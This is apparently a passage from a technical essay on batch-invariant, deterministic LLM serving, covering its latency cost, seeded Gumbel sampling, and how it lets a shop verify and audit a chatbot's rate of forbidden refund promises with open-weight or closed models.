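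The 10.3 in Xin and colleagues' range is similarly unrepresentative. Their highest ratios come from tests in which requests arrived faster than the slow mode could answer them, so the queue kept growing. When they reduced the load to suit each system, the deterministic modes took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as DETENT in the two cases they describe.

Competitors also measured larger slowdowns than the developers did. Xin and colleagues adapted LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang. At 12 requests per second, with 2% of them deterministic, LLM-42's median latency was about 20% above standard serving, compared with the 3% that Gond and colleagues report. The two teams used different versions of the H100, which may explain part of the gap. Thinking Machines Lab found that its matrix multiplication kernel was about 20% slower than the standard library, while Gond and colleagues found a loss of 63%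 at peak speed for one operation in Llama-3.1-8B.

The evidence indicates that deterministic serving raises latency by well under 100% in a well-tuned system. Someone who didn't build the system still needs to confirm the lowest figures.

### What does a verifier gain?

At temperature zero, a batch-invariant model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. One call is therefore enough to tell whether the answer to the shop's refund prompt breaks the requirement, barring scoring mistakes. If the shop's customers could send only 500 different prompts, 500 calls would give the exact share of prompts that fail. If the range of prompts is unlimited, the shop can sample them at random, as Eshra and colleagues did. They assumed that each prompt has a fixed answer, which would be true of a model served this way.

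Above temperature zero, each answer is a function of its seed, yᵢ = g(sᵢ), with the same g for every run. Functions of independent variables are independent, so independent seeds give independent, identically distributed answers even if the serving state lasts for hours. The shop could send all 2,995 calls in one afternoon and use the zero-failure bound unchanged.

This argument requires the server to be batch-invariant for sampled answers too. SGLang's deterministic mode did not meet this requirement when other requests in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p. DETENT avoids the problem by accepting only requests that use seeded temperature sampling. With that restriction, its throughput was 8% to 16% below that of standard serving.

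Comparisons between runs also become simpler, because it no longer matters whether two customers' requests meet the same serving state.

Repeatability also makes changes easier to detect. If a saved prompt at temperature zero gives a different answer, something other than the load has changed, so busy periods no longer cause false alarms. Long answers can reveal even small changes. *MarginGate* found swaps in 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens. At those rates, if swaps are equally likely at every token, a change no larger than ordinary rounding would alter a 1,000-token answer at least 95% of the time.

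An auditor with the same deployment can also check the shop's records by rerunning some of the seeds. If 10% of the saved answers were false, 30 randomly chosen reruns would miss all of them only 4% of the time.

### Does determinism hide rare behaviour?

*Stochastic CHAOS* argues that deterministic inference is harmful as a general standard. A language model defines a distribution over answers, and a tester who sees one fixed answer per prompt learns nothing about the others. The paper accepts deterministic modes for debugging and regression tests but favors having providers keep the distribution stable.

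Its first experiment tested 17 models on four language tasks, using the original questions and reworded versions with the same correct answers. The measure was accuracy on the reworded questions divided by accuracy on the originals. For Claude, this ratio was 0.79 to 0.82 with one greedy answer per question, and 0.85 to 0.91 with a majority vote over ten answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

This shows a benefit from sampling ten answers and voting, but it doesn't test batch invariance. The "deterministic" condition was greedy decoding. Several of the models, including Claude and GPT-4o, are closed, so the researchers could not have installed batch-invariant kernels for them. Deterministic inference and temperature zero are separate choices, but the paper treats them as the same thing.

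SGLang's seeded sampler shows why. For each token, it turns the seed into a number uᵢ that behaves like a random draw between 0 and 1, and then picks the token with the largest value of

zᵢ/T − ln(−ln uᵢ)

The added term is called Gumbel noise. Let wᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T). Picking the largest value is the same as picking the smallest value of (−ln uᵢ)/wᵢ, which is an exponential waiting time with rate wᵢ. The chance that token i comes first is its share of the total rate, wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ, which is the softmax probability. Over many seeds, each token therefore appears as often as in ordinary sampling, even though any one seed always gives the same token.

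A refund promise with a probability of 0.001 is thus as likely to appear in 2,995 seeded answers as in 2,995 unseeded ones. If it appears in a seeded answer, the shop can reproduce it. Batch-invariant seeded sampling also provides the stable distribution that the paper requires, at least across different loads.

The objection does apply to testers who respond to a deterministic server by running each prompt once at temperature zero. It also partly applies if the shop uses the same seeds for every new version, because a provider that knew those seeds could adjust the model until those answers passed. The shop should draw new seeds for each test and keep them private until the test is finished.

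### What determinism leaves open

The definition of batch invariance holds M, D and C fixed, so it does not cover changes to any of them. Zhao and colleagues explicitly exclude differences in hardware, kernel version, number format and how the model is split across processors. If a provider runs two processor types, each may produce repeatable outputs that differ from the other's. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* aims at agreement between processor types, which the batch-invariant BF16 kernels do not provide.

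Two of Anthropic's 2025 faults, requests sent to the wrong kind of server and misconfigured TPU servers, were deployment problems that could have occurred even if each server had been batch-invariant. The faulty top-k code did depend on batch size, so a comparison across batches might have exposed it. But the same comparison would miss a bug that dropped the most likely token in every batch.

Xin et al. and Zhao et al. also assume that, mathematically, the model's output depends only on the request. That is false for a mixture-of-experts server that drops tokens when an expert is full, and fixing the order of addition doesn't make such a server deterministic. Even with a deterministic model, an agent can behave differently from run to run if its tools return different data.

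A customer must also trust the provider's claim that serving is deterministic, because repeated calls can return the same output for other reasons, such as a cache of complete answers. Rerunning the request on independent hardware would be a much better check, but it requires the model's weights.

### Closed providers and open weights

It is unclear whether any major closed provider now offers batch-invariant serving, though what they have published suggests that none does. Anthropic warns that identical inputs may give different outputs at temperature zero, and its request options don't include a seed. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites OpenAI documentation from 2024 that promised only "mostly consistent" answers for a fixed seed. Gond and colleagues say deterministic inference is largely confined to debugging and verification. According to Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek uses deterministic execution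 with its V4 model for debugging and reproducible training, but its API customers may not get it.

Someone who runs an open-weight model can switch on deterministic serving. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documents a single setting for this, which works on recent Nvidia processors and some from AMD and Intel. The developers have tested it with models including DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-30B-A3B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but still label it a beta feature. SGLang has a similar option, which LMSYS at first recommended mainly for debugging. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* now lists production among the option's uses.

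For a test the size of the shop's, processing one request at a time may be enough. Gond and colleagues measured about 85 tokens per second for each of ten simultaneous requests to Llama-3.1-8B. At that speed, generating 2,995 answers of 200 tokens one after another would take about two hours. The shop would also have to turn off the prefix cache or make sure every request uses it in the same way.

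The exact guarantee applies to the answers customers receive only if the shop serves them with the same configuration it tested. If it tests in deterministic mode but deploys in the faster standard mode, rounding may shift the refund rate slightly.

Self-hosting also lets the shop prevent drift, which batch invariance alone cannot do. The shop decides when the weights, software and hardware change, so it can keep the tested configuration for as long as it likes. The sample statement allowed 0.002 for drift, without evidence for that figure. If the configuration, prompt and settings stay the same, the allowance falls to zero, barring faults.

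When the shop does upgrade, it can run the 2,995 saved seeds on the new configuration. This is a valid new test as long as nobody has tuned the upgrade to those seeds, and employees need to read only the answers that have changed. The result applies only to the open-weight model, so if the shop prefers a closed model for its quality, it can't use the open-weight model's clean record to estimate the closed model's refund rate.
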